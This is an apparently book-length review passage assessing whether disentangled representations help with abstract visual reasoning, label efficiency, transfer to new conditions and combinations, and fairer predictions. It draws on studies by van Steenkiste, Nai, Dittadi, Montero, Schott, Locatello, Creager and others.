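van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, looked for a saving on a harder task than predicting single factors. They used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Eight pictures fill a three-by-three grid except for the bottom right corner, and the solver picks the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers generated each puzzle as follows:

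1. Choose at random whether one, two or three factors stay constant along each row, and which ones.
2. For each row, draw a value for every constant factor. The objects might all be red in the first row and all blue in the second.
3. Draw the other factors at random, but redraw any that happen to be constant in both of the first two rows.
4. Make five wrong answers from the right one by redrawing the free factors and one of the constant factors until the picture breaks the rule.

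The pictures came from 3DShapes and from a version of dSprites with coloured shapes, grey backgrounds and no rotation. The researchers trained 360 encoders on single pictures without labels, using β-VAE and related methods, and froze them. For each encoder they trained ten reasoning networks, 3,600 in all, which received only that encoder's codes for the pictures. For each candidate answer, a reasoning network compares all pairs among the eight given pictures and the candidate, and combines the comparisons into a score. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each with 32 newly generated puzzles, so the number of steps also gives the number of labelled examples used.

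Up to about 20,000 steps, the β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score correlated strongly with accuracy on both datasets. DCI Disentanglement correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By 100,000 steps, none of the scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it much better. This makes sense because a network with enough examples can learn to use an entangled code but cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

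van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that disentangled codes are more sample-efficient on these puzzles. But they were using "few samples" in an unusual sense. At 32 puzzles per step, 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 labelled puzzles, and even their earliest measurement, at 1,000 steps, came after 32,000. In the earlier study, classifiers had between 10 and 10,000 labels. The puzzles therefore provide evidence of faster learning, but not of an advantage for someone who has a few hundred labels.

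They also don't confirm Bengio's explanation. Only one to three factors are constant in a given puzzle, but which factors these are changes from puzzle to puzzle. A network needs all six factors to solve all the puzzles, so it can't learn to ignore any.

The advantage may instead come from comparing pictures. If colour has its own latent, that latent stays the same along a row of red objects, whereas in a mixed code every latent may change. The β-VAE metric and the FactorVAE score use a similar comparison, holding one factor fixed and measuring how the latents vary. The researchers gave this similarity as a likely reason why these two scores predicted accuracy best. The correlation might therefore be weaker on tasks that don't involve looking for shared factors.

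### Disentanglement or informativeness

Another explanation is that the codes with high scores were better in some other way. Ng's result gives a reason to suspect this, because his rotationally invariant learners include neural networks. The reasoning networks are not exactly invariant, because Adam, the optimizer used to train them, scales the update of each weight separately. Still, such a network is unlikely to depend heavily on whether each factor lies along a single latent. It should depend more on what the code contains and how nonlinearly the code mixes the factors.

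van Steenkiste and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing disentanglement with reconstruction error. Early in training, the FactorVAE score predicted accuracy much better, even among the half of the models that were most accurate in the end. But reconstruction error only measures how well the decoder can rebuild the pixels. A code can allow good reconstructions and still be hard for another learner to use.

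Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, made a more direct comparison. They trained 720 encoders on the same two datasets. Half were VAEs like those in the earlier study, and half used BYOL, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of a picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. BYOL does not explicitly encourage separate factors. For each encoder, they trained five of the earlier reasoning networks and five transformers (the type of network used in current language models) for 10,000 steps each.

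The table shows the best average accuracy for each kind of encoder. MED is a disentanglement score similar to DCI that allows a fairer comparison between codes of different lengths.

| Puzzles and reasoning network | Best VAE | Its MED | Best BYOL | Its MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, earlier network | 84.8% | 0.60 | 87.1% | 0.13 |
| 3DShapes, transformer | 87.0% | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.12 |
| dSprites variant, earlier network | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
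| dSprites variant, transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

Each accuracy is an average over five networks whose scores often differed by several points, so the smaller gaps don't show that BYOL is better. The BYOL codes also had between 32 and 256 latents, far more than the ten in the VAEs. But the results show that codes with very little disentanglement can work about as well as more disentangled ones on these puzzles.

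Nai and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of accuracy and tested informativeness, which they measured by training logistic regression on 10,000 labelled pictures to predict each factor from the whole code. On 3DShapes, informativeness correlated with puzzle accuracy more strongly than any disentanglement score, at every stage they checked and for both kinds of encoder. Among the BYOL codes, disentanglement correlated weakly or even negatively with accuracy.

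As a check, the earlier study had also used a version of logistic regression that trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value of a factor. Nai and colleagues found that this version predicted the factors less accurately and that its results correlated less with puzzle accuracy. They argued that the earlier study had therefore underestimated informativeness.

Among the VAEs, more informative codes also tended to be more disentangled. To separate the two properties, Nai and colleagues compared each code with the five codes closest to it in informativeness. They subtracted the average disentanglement score of these neighbours from the code's own score:

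$$\text{adjusted score}=s-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i$$

A positive adjusted score means a code is more disentangled than others that are about equally informative. These scores correlated only mildly with accuracy, and the small remaining benefit appeared within the first 2,000 steps. Nai and colleagues concluded that disentanglement is not necessary for abstract visual reasoning and that informativeness explains the benefits earlier researchers had reported.

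### What can be said in reply

The conclusion that disentanglement isn't necessary is well supported, because a single entangled code that works well is enough to establish it. But van Steenkiste and colleagues had argued only that disentangling helps, and something can help without being necessary.

The claim that informativeness explains the benefit is easier to dispute. Logistic regression's accuracy depends both on whether a code contains the factors and on whether a weighted sum of latents can extract them. Nai and colleagues chose a linear classifier because they wanted to measure ease of use as well. When they tried a more powerful neural network instead, accuracy hardly differed between VAEs. This suggests that the codes differed less in what they contained than in how easily a simple learner could use it.

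Bengio had expected disentangling to bring this kind of ease of use. If a training method makes factors easier to read with a weighted sum, and that speeds up later learning, then comparing only codes that are equally easy to read removes part of the method's benefit. The remaining benefit comes mostly from lining up each factor with a single latent. Nai and colleagues found little of that benefit, which is about what one would expect from Ng's and Lachapelle's results for neural networks on a task that uses every factor.

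The benefit in the first 2,000 steps also matters more than its size suggests, because sample efficiency is about early learning. Those steps already use 64,000 labelled puzzles, far more than are available to many people who need to save labels.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) distinguish keeping information from storing it in a form that one rule can read. In one experiment, they changed the coordinates of a code reversibly, so no information was lost. The code scored 0.41 on new tasks when all examples shared the same coordinates, but only 0.02 when the coordinates differed from example to example. Undoing the changes restored the original score. A change shared by all examples is much less of a problem, because a sufficiently flexible learner can adjust to it, as it can to a rotation.

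Meng and colleagues also trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to preserve distinctions they expected later tasks to need. This raised performance on compatible new tasks by 0.17 when labels were few. With full supervision the gain was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero. As with the puzzles, the choice of code mattered most when labels were scarce, although this study did not test disentanglement.

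### Newer models, tested with 100 labels

Better disentangled models might have changed the 2019 result, and such models now exist for toy data. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, report a DCI Disentanglement score of 0.977 on 3DShapes, compared with 0.613 for β-TCVAE. Their model learns to move random noise along a continuous path until it becomes the compressed form of an image. An encoder produces 20 short vectors that guide this movement and are meant to represent separate factors. A penalty discourages different vectors from controlling the same parts of the movement.

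The test of label efficiency used boosted trees to predict the factors. The results were scored with the 2019 efficiency ratio, which is accuracy with 100 labelled pictures divided by accuracy with 10,000. The four rival methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. MPI3D-toy contains simple computer-generated pictures of the robot arm in MPI3D.

| Model | DCI, 3DShapes | Accuracy kept, 3DShapes | DCI, MPI3D-toy | Accuracy kept, MPI3D-toy |
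|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 73.2% | 0.337 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 74.6% | 0.528 | 74.5% |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 77.2% | 0.685 | 70.1% |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 86.3% | 0.627 | 75.7% |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.977 | 89.0% | 0.710 | 75.9% |

The new model kept 89.0% of its reference accuracy on 3DShapes, against 86.3% for the best rival. On MPI3D-toy it led by only 0.2 points, much smaller than its standard deviation of 1.2 points.

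This test should favour disentangled codes, since boosted trees split on single latents and each task depends on only one factor. But the disentanglement score does not reliably predict which method keeps more of its accuracy. EncDiff has a higher score than DyGA on both datasets but kept about 9 points less of its accuracy on 3DShapes and almost 6 points less on MPI3D-toy.

As in 2019, the ratio can be high even when the reference accuracy is low. Chi and colleagues found that they could predict the factors almost perfectly from their model's code on 3DShapes, which suggests a high reference accuracy. But they give no comparable figures for the other models, so the table doesn't show which model would be most accurate with 100 labels. The models also differ in architecture and training, either of which could affect how many labels a classifier needs.

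Chi and colleagues also trained a version of their model without the penalty that separates the vectors. It had a DCI score of 0.946 on 3DShapes, compared with 0.977 for the full model. Testing both versions with 100 labels would have held most other factors constant.

A stricter test would be to rotate the code from one trained model and count how many labels boosted trees need before and after. Both codes would have the same length and contain the same information, so any difference would have to come from how the factors line up with the latents. Lachapelle and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their simulation, with linear mixtures of artificial factors. Repeating it with codes learned from images would take little compute, because it wouldn't require training a new encoder.

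## Transfer to new conditions and new combinations

In most of the experiments on saving labels, the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. The promise of transfer is about what happens when something changes. Researchers have used the word for at least three kinds of change, and the benefit depends on a different condition in each case:

| What changes | Example with the heart pictures | What has to hold |
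|---|---|---|
| The task | An encoder learned from unlabelled pictures, and a new task asks how far each heart is turned | The code has kept the factor that the task needs |
| The data | A predictor that learned to locate white hearts now gets red ones | The encoder still gives the right position for a red heart, and the predictor doesn't rely on colour |
| The combination | Squares only ever appeared on the left, and now one appears on the right | The encoder gives both "square" and "right" for a picture unlike any in training |

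Bengio's argument that tasks share factors concerns only a change of task. The usual argument for transfer to new data or new combinations of factors is that a change in one factor should affect only that factor's latent, so whatever a learner has built on the other latents keeps working. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that learns to pick up oranges in blue rooms and avoid apples in red rooms. If its representation merges object and room, the agent may learn only that an orange in a blue room is good, which doesn't help it with an orange in a red room. If object and room have separate latents, it can learn to pick up oranges and ignore the room.

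This works only if the encoder still reads the factors correctly after the change. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, described a picture as x = g(y), where y lists the factor values and g is the process that draws them. A perfect encoder f reverses the drawing:

$$f(g(y)) = y$$

Training can enforce disentanglement only for the factor values and combinations that occur in the training pictures. If those pictures include no red hearts, an encoder could get a perfect disentanglement score on them and still give the wrong position for every red heart. Proofs that a method recovers the true factors also hold only for the training distribution, as Schott and colleagues pointed out.

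### Two early demonstrations

In a June 2016 test, Higgins and colleagues trained models on about 55% of the factor combinations in dSprites, a dataset of shapes. Every value of every factor appeared in training, but some combinations did not. For instance, there were no small squares at any position or angle. They then computed their disentanglement score on the missing combinations. The version they used at the time measured how well a linear classifier could name the one factor that differed between two pictures. A model with β = 4 did well, and one with β = 0 did significantly worse.

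The β = 0 baseline was easy to beat because it has no KL penalty, which even an ordinary VAE keeps. The score also ignored shape. If an encoder encoded a small square as a small ellipse, its position latents would still change when the square moved, and the classifier would still correctly output "position". So the test shows that the model could track changes in position, size and angle in unfamiliar pictures, but not that it could recognise a small square.

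In a second test, the researchers gave the encoder pictures of mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, none of which were in its training data. They used a linear map, fitted on half of the new pictures, to connect it to a decoder trained on the new shapes. On a measure of mismatched pixels, where lower is better, the disentangled model scored 0.42 and the entangled one 0.93. The disentangled model got position, size and rotation roughly right but sometimes confused the shapes.

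DARLA applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a β-VAE to encode pictures of the environment, without using rewards. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy, or rule for choosing actions, on its latents. To test transfer, they changed the environment and ran the policy without further training.

In one environment, a three-dimensional game, the agent gained a point for collecting a can or a balloon and lost one for a hat or a cake. It learned about balloons and cakes in both a green room and a pink room, but about cans and hats only in the green room. The test put cans and hats in the pink room. In the other environment, a simulated robot arm learned to reach for an object. The tests used either a simulated arm with new object colours and mostly new camera angles, or a real arm.

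Higgins and colleagues compared DARLA with versions of the same agent that used an entangled β-VAE or a denoising autoencoder as the encoder. They also compared it with standard agents and with UNREAL, an agent that learns additional tasks without rewards. DARLA did significantly better than the versions with other encoders, and its median improvement over the baseline algorithms was 270.3%. All the encoders had learned from the same pictures, so DARLA's advantage over the versions with other encoders can't be due to more training pictures.

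Locatello and colleagues suggested in 2019 that something other than disentanglement may explain successes like DARLA's, and DARLA's design does not rule this out. Its disentangled β-VAE had a much higher β than the entangled one and kept less information. For the robot arm, it used 8 of its 32 latents, while the entangled model used all 32. The researchers found DARLA's success surprising because of this lost information. But a less detailed code also gives a policy less to overfit to, so it might transfer better even if its latents mixed the factors.

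The researchers also trained encoders with different values of β and found that those with higher disentanglement scores transferred better in the game (r = 0.6). But disentanglement may not explain the better transfer, because changing β also changes how much information the code keeps. The encoder's training for the game had also included every object in both rooms, so the test combination was new only to the policy. The test therefore didn't show whether the encoder could represent a combination it hadn't seen, which the transfer argument most depends on.

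### New colours and a real robot

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer to conditions that were new only to the downstream predictor separately from transfer to conditions that were also new to the encoder.

The dataset contains one million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube in a bowl, and 1,809 photographs of the real set-up. Seven factors describe each picture: three joint angles, two coordinates for the cube, and the cube's rotation and colour. The finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations are impossible and the factors are correlated, unlike those in dSprites. The simulated pictures cover about 0.065% of the roughly 1.52 billion possible states.

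The researchers trained 1,080 VAEs on simulated pictures with eight cube colours. Half the models had weak supervision, and only these became highly disentangled. For each model, they trained boosted trees and small neural networks to predict the factors from the code, then measured the prediction errors for every factor except colour.

In the tests that used only colours the encoder had seen in training, the predictors learned from cubes in one or four of the eight colours and were tested on others. Greater disentanglement correlated with smaller errors, strongly for boosted trees and mildly for neural networks.

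A small calculation shows why the type of predictor matters. Let p be the cube's position and c its colour, on a scale where red is 0, and compare the code (p, c) with the mixed code

$$u=\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{p-c}{\sqrt2}$$

If all the training cubes are red, then p = √2·u, so trees can learn to predict position from u alone. For a cube with colour 0.4, the same rule wrongly gives p + 0.4. This can't happen with the separate code, because the colour latent never varies in training and splitting on it wouldn't improve a tree's fit. A linear predictor with an L2 penalty would give u and v equal weights and recover p exactly from (u + v)/√2, so it would transfer equally well with either code. Ng found the same difference between learners for sample efficiency.

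In the other tests, the encoder was given pictures unlike its training data. With four new cube colours, the correlation was weaker, though still noticeable for boosted trees. With real photographs, it was minor at best. Adding noise to the training pictures helped more clearly, and the predictors then located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis. These results support disentanglement as a predictor of performance mainly under conditions included in the encoder's training data. Dittadi and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, where they call it "a good predictor" of performance under new conditions.

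In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) extended the work to reinforcement learning on the same robot. They froze 240 encoders and trained 11,520 policies on the encoders' codes, some to reach the cube and others to push it to a goal. The policies received the joint angles directly, so they needed the encoder mainly to locate the cube.

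Almost all the policies learned a new task on familiar data. On reaching, rewards were higher when the encoder's model reconstructed pictures well and a small neural network could accurately predict the factors from its code. This resembles the late stage of the reasoning puzzles, when reconstruction error was the better predictor. DARLA had reported that policies learned faster in the original environment with more disentangled encoders, which resembles the puzzles' early stage. For a new task, the evidence supports reusing a learned code that has kept the necessary factors. Disentangling may also speed up learning, although the puzzle results suggest that informativeness explains much of that gain.

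Träuble and colleagues next changed the cube to colours that the encoder had been trained on but the policy hadn't. Some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with success at reaching the cube. When the researchers compared similarly informative codes, much as Nai and colleagues later did for the puzzles, these correlations disappeared. When the colours were new to the encoder as well, there was no correlation even before adjusting for informativeness.

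The policies were neural networks, which have no built-in preference for single latents, so they may not have exploited the disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues therefore repeated all the training with an L1 penalty on the first layer of each policy, which should favour separate factors by Ng's argument. These policies generally transferred better, but transfer still had no clear link with disentanglement.

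The agents still often transferred well. When the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere in a colour from the policy's training, every policy got within 5 cm of it on average, although the encoder's training data contained no spheres. They also tested 50 policies with green and blue cubes on the real robot, and about 80% got that close. They had chosen these policies by how well simple factor predictors, trained on the same codes, performed on real photographs. Testing predictors this way directly measures whether the encoder still captures the factors under the new conditions, and the results predicted the agents' success much better than disentanglement did.

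This evidence is stronger than DARLA's because it covers many more encoders and adjusts for informativeness, but it comes from one robot and two tasks that depend on few factors. The best-supported benefit of disentangling under data shifts is therefore narrow. It helps learners that use latents one at a time, such as boosted trees, when the encoder's training already covered the new conditions.

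Disentanglement itself can sometimes survive a larger change, such as a move to a new dataset. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) applied an encoder trained on coloured dSprites images to 3DShapes without retraining it, and single latents were still enough to classify the floor and wall colours. The paper concludes that the properties of a disentangled code carry over between suitable synthetic datasets, especially those that share factors. But with another pair of datasets, classifiers did less well on colour, which was a new factor in the second dataset. Retraining the encoder improved colour classification more when the classifier used the whole code than when it used a reduced one, which suggests that colour did not get a latent of its own.

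### Combinations that training left out

People who have seen only blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentangled models can do something similar. They removed certain combinations from dSprites and 3DShapes, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the rest, and asked the models to reconstruct the missing pictures. The tests had three levels of difficulty:

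- **One small group missing.** The researchers divided the values of each of the five dSprites factors into three bins, which gives 243 combinations of bins, and removed one. The model never saw ellipses of a certain size and angle in one corner, but it saw very similar pictures.
- **A whole range missing.** The model never saw a square on the right side, whatever its size, angle or height. It did see squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
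- **Values missing.** The model never saw any shape on the right side, so it had to extrapolate beyond the positions it knew.

All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled they were. They failed in different ways, though. When a square appeared on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

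Since none of the trained models was perfectly disentangled, Montero and colleagues also gave a decoder the true factor values. It scored better on their reconstruction measure but still failed to draw the combinations missing from training. So even if an encoder correctly identifies "square" and "right", a decoder that was never trained to draw a square on the right may be unable to do so.

The researchers then tried a task that requires recombining factors. The model receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first picture with the shape from the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, for which lower is better:

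| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small group | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The models became highly disentangled without any extra penalty, but they still failed the harder tests. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models succeed by relying on similarity to training pictures rather than by recombining factors. They suspected that some earlier studies reporting success had used something like the easiest test, because it was unclear exactly which combinations those studies had left out.

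A model that only has to identify the factors might do better than one that has to generate images. Schott and colleagues tested this with 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models, including disentangled VAEs, networks trained directly on labels and networks pretrained on large sets of photographs. They used dSprites, 3DShapes, the real photographs in MPI3D and a new set of generated celebrity faces. They trained on about 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest, which contained new combinations of factor values, values between those in training or values beyond them.

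Performance usually fell on all three kinds of test, with exceptions such as new combinations and intermediate values in 3DShapes. Schott and colleagues suggested that 3DShapes is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot.

For values beyond the training range, the researchers compared how far the prediction and the true value lay from the training mean ȳ:

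$$r=\frac{|f(x)-\bar y|}{|y-\bar y|}$$

Suppose the sizes in training average 2.5 and the model gets an object of size 6. If it predicts 4, then r = (4 − 2.5)/(6 − 2.5), or about 0.43. Schott and colleagues found that r was mostly between 0 and 1 for networks trained on labels. Whatever their architecture, these networks tended to predict values within the training range.

However, when only one factor was out of range, the models still predicted the others about as well as usual, though less consistently. This fulfils part of the promise of transfer, since the models could still predict position when the size was unfamiliar. But ordinary networks trained on labels could do this too, so the advantage isn't specific to disentangled representations.

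Among the disentangling methods, higher DCI Disentanglement went with better predictions on the tests (r = 0.63), although the strength of the correlation varied between datasets and splits. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether disentanglement or informativeness was responsible, and these methods did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels. Schott and colleagues then replaced the encoder with an ideal one that gave the true factors of the test pictures, up to their order and sign. A predictor trained on this code generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. The obstacle to prediction was therefore the encoder, since disentangling the training pictures doesn't produce a code that is disentangled on new ones.

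*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, shows that encoders often move the codes for missing combinations towards combinations they have seen. This happened even in models that were almost perfectly disentangled on familiar pictures. It also happened when the researchers trained encoders directly to output the true factor values, so the decoder was not the only cause.

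These models did reconstruct images from some missing ranges, such as an unfamiliar pairing of floor and wall colour in 3DShapes. Montero and colleagues attributed this to floor and wall colour determining different pixels, which lets a model learn each separately. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they combine. By this account, DARLA's cans in a pink room were a fairly easy combination, since the object and the walls mostly occupy different parts of the picture.

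Later tests of new combinations have mostly agreed with the negative results. In one test from *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a classifier had to name both the shape and the size of objects in unfamiliar combinations. With codes from a β-VAE, its accuracy was 0% on dSprites, 2.34% on MPI3D and 14.75% on 3DShapes. Some other models reached nearly 30% on 3DShapes after a correction for chance. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies of VAEs that found either no relation between disentanglement and success on new combinations or an inverse one. Both studies used a single number for each latent, and the paper argues for using vectors instead.

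It was still unclear in 2025 and 2026 whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that some researchers have found benefits in specific settings, while others have found that disentanglement and success on new combinations aren't necessarily linked. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also describes the relationship as unclear and the evidence for a benefit as limited. The evidence suggests that models can handle new combinations when the pictures left out of training closely resemble familiar ones or when the factors affect separate parts of the picture. It doesn't support the general promise that a model can recombine whatever factors it has separated.

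A small experiment suggests that the learner using the representation matters too. Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, gave two systems the same perfectly disentangled input, ready-made lists of object attributes such as shape and colour. The systems had to match these to descriptions, such as "green ball", that had never occurred in training. Liu and Cao's own system, which learns separately what each word implies about each attribute, chose correctly every time. The other, modelled on the image-and-text system CLIP, turns the whole description into a single vector. It was right 68.8% of the time on one dataset and 57.9% on the other.

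## Fairer predictions

Fairness was added late to the promised benefits. In 2012 and 2013, Bengio and his co-authors argued for keeping every factor, but they did not ask whether predictions would treat groups of people equally. Someone who wants sex to have no influence on a prediction needs a way to remove one factor, which is nearly the opposite of keeping them all.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, came close to promising fairer predictions. The first advantage they listed was invariance, since a user can drop the latents that encode a nuisance factor. They did not use the word "fairness" in the main text, but their closing remarks raise a related problem. Some dependencies in photographs of faces are natural, such as women rarely having beards. Others come from data collection, as when a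 dataset contains many more smiling men than smiling women. They left both kinds to future work.

A year later, after their large study had found few concrete benefits, Locatello and colleagues suggested fairness as a promising place to look for them. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) then tested the idea in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* and described their results as support for the "conjectures" of these two papers. That description credited the papers with more than they had said, since one had discussed nuisance factors and the other had proposed a topic for research. By 2021, Zhu and colleagues were listing fairness among the usual applications of disentangled representations.

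### How a mixed code can make predictions unfair

In the fairness study, Locatello and colleagues used a definition called demographic parity. It requires every prediction to be equally common in all groups:

$$p(\hat y=y\mid s=s_1)=p(\hat y=y\mid s=s_2)\quad\text{for all } y, s_1, s_2$$

Here ŷ is the prediction and s is the sensitive attribute, such as sex. To measure how far a predictor departs from parity, they compared its predictions for each group with its predictions overall:

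$$\text{unfairness}(\hat y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} TV\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big)$$

|S| is the number of values the attribute can take. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A score of 0 means parity.

A predictor can violate parity even if the attribute has nothing to do with the target. Suppose a program has to tell whether people in photographs are smiling. Half the people are women, and half of each sex are smiling. Let y be 1 for a smile and s be 1 for a woman. A disentangled code stores (y, s), while a mixed one stores u = y + s and v = y − s. If a learner may use only one threshold on one latent, it might choose the rule u > 0.5:

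| Person | u | v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman | 2 | 0 | smiling |
| Smiling man | 1 | 1 | smiling |
| Unsmiling woman | 1 | −1 | smiling (wrong) |
| Unsmiling man | 0 | 0 | not smiling |

The program predicts a smile for every woman but only half the men. Overall it predicts a smile for 75% of people, so each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points and the unfairness score is 0.25. No other single threshold on u or v has an accuracy above 75%. With the disentangled code, one threshold on y gives perfect accuracy and an unfairness score of 0.

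A second split on v would correct the error, as would the linear rule u + v > 1, so the benefit of disentangling again depends on the learner.

Locatello and colleagues also proved that even the best possible predictor can violate parity when target and attribute are independent. In their counterexample, the observation is x = min(y, s). For example, a disease might affect half of all men and half of all women but show up on a scan only in men. If there are equally many men and women, a patient with a clear scan has the disease with probability 1/3. A predictor that follows these probabilities reports the disease for every positive scan and for a third of the clear ones. It therefore reports the disease in 2/3 of men and 1/3 of women, which gives an unfairness score of 1/6.

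No representation can repair this, because a woman's scan holds no information about whether she is ill. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that disentanglement may not help in such cases. The theorem shows that unfairness can arise even when target and attribute are uncorrelated, but the argument for disentangling depends on cases like the smiles, where the information is present but mixed.

### The test on independent factors

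The researchers reused the 12,600 models and seven datasets from the earlier study. For each model, they used every possible pair of factors as target and sensitive attribute. They trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target from the code, without giving them the sensitive attribute. This produced more than 90,000 predictors. They then varied the sensitive factor in the simulator, measured how the predictions changed, and averaged the unfairness across each model's tasks.

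Unfairness scores reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets, although all the factors were independent. Higher scores on every disentanglement metric except Modularity correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset. The correlation was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, followed by MIG.

But accuracy could explain much of this. When target and attribute are independent, a predictor that is always right satisfies parity, so all unfairness comes from errors. More disentangled codes also tended to allow more accurate predictions. The researchers therefore adjusted the disentanglement and unfairness scores for accuracy, using the five-neighbour comparison that Nai and colleagues later applied to informativeness. The correlations weakened but mostly remained, though they disappeared on SmallNORB for DCI Disentanglement, MIG and SAP, and on 3DShapes for the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores.

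In another test, the researchers picked the most accurate predictor for a task from those trained on different representations. It was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This lets people look for fairer predictors without knowing the sensitive attribute or computing a disentanglement score, but only as long as more accurate predictors also tend to be fairer.

The study is reasonable evidence that disentangling helps boosted trees avoid one source of unfairness. It did not test neural networks, which are less likely to rely on single latents. Its datasets contained no people, and the "sensitive attribute" was a property such as an object's size or the colour of a floor, which the datasets' designers had made independent of every possible target. Later results on such data have the same limitation. *α-TCVAE* (2024) reports unfairness scores comparable to or better than those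 of earlier VAEs, with a larger improvement on MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm, but those photographs also cover combinations of factors chosen in advance.

### Labelling the attributes to remove

Locatello and colleagues hoped for fairness with respect to sensitive attributes that nobody had recorded. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, instead used labels for the sensitive attributes to decide where the model would store those attributes. They wanted one representation that people could later adapt to different tasks and groups.

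Their model, FFVAE, gives each sensitive attribute a_j its own latent b_j and puts everything else into a group of latents z. Training adds two terms to the usual VAE objective. One rewards the model when b_j predicts a_j, and the other penalises statistical dependence among the b latents and between them and z. The latents within z may depend on one another, so most of the representation can stay entangled. To make predictions fair with respect to sex, a user deletes the latent for sex or replaces it with noise. To protect a subgroup, such as women over 60, the user does the same with the latents for sex and age. The model needs sensitive labels during training but not afterwards.

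Creager and colleagues first tested this on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. The task was to predict position without disadvantaging any shape. They measured the parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the predictor gives a positive answer. FFVAE removed almost all of the gap with very little loss of accuracy. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, they deleted the latent most correlated with shape, but this reduced the gap by no more than about 0.05.

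Results on real data were mixed. One test used data on 1,994 neighbourhoods to predict violent crime while protecting attributes such as the share of Black residents. FFVAE was generally more accurate than its rivals but not better for every subgroup. The other test used celebrity photographs to predict heavy makeup, and the sensitive attributes were being male, being chubby and wearing glasses. Neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no solution with a small gap. Creager and colleagues concluded that no model performed robustly across all subgroups in the real data.

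### When the attribute and the target are correlated

In most real cases, a sensitive attribute is correlated with the target, so even a perfect predictor violates parity. If 60% of men and 40% of women in a dataset have some qualification, a perfect predictor has a parity gap of 20 points. Perfect disentanglement doesn't change this, because a predictor that uses only the latent for the qualification will still give men positive answers more often. If the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, any predictor that satisfies parity must be wrong for at least 10% of people.

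The usual training methods also become less likely to separate the factors. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, illustrated this with foot length and body height. A VAE with one latent for each and an independent prior would generate many short people with large feet, who are rare in the data. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its latents are entangled. The training objective, which was meant to encourage disentangling, can therefore favor entangled latents.

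They trained 4,260 models to see what happens in practice. In 3DShapes, for example, they made an object's size depend on the viewing angle. At high correlations, the two latents typically encoded mixtures of size and angle. One followed the direction in which both increased together, and the other followed the direction perpendicular to it. A score for how hard the pair was to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the median for other pairs stayed near 0.09. Unfairness also rose with correlation. Standard disentanglement scores computed over all factors did not reveal the problem, so a model could score well while mixing the two correlated factors.

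Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to partly separate the two latents after training, which reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Weak supervision from pairs of pictures that differ in one factor also reduced unfairness, but the researchers noted that such pairs may be impossible to collect for attributes like sex or race.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision cannot make statistically independent parts of a code accurately represent correlated factors. If sex and qualification are correlated in the data, a latent that accurately records sex and another that accurately records qualification must also be correlated. The paper instead proposes conditional independence, which allows parts of the code to share the correlation in the data but no other information.

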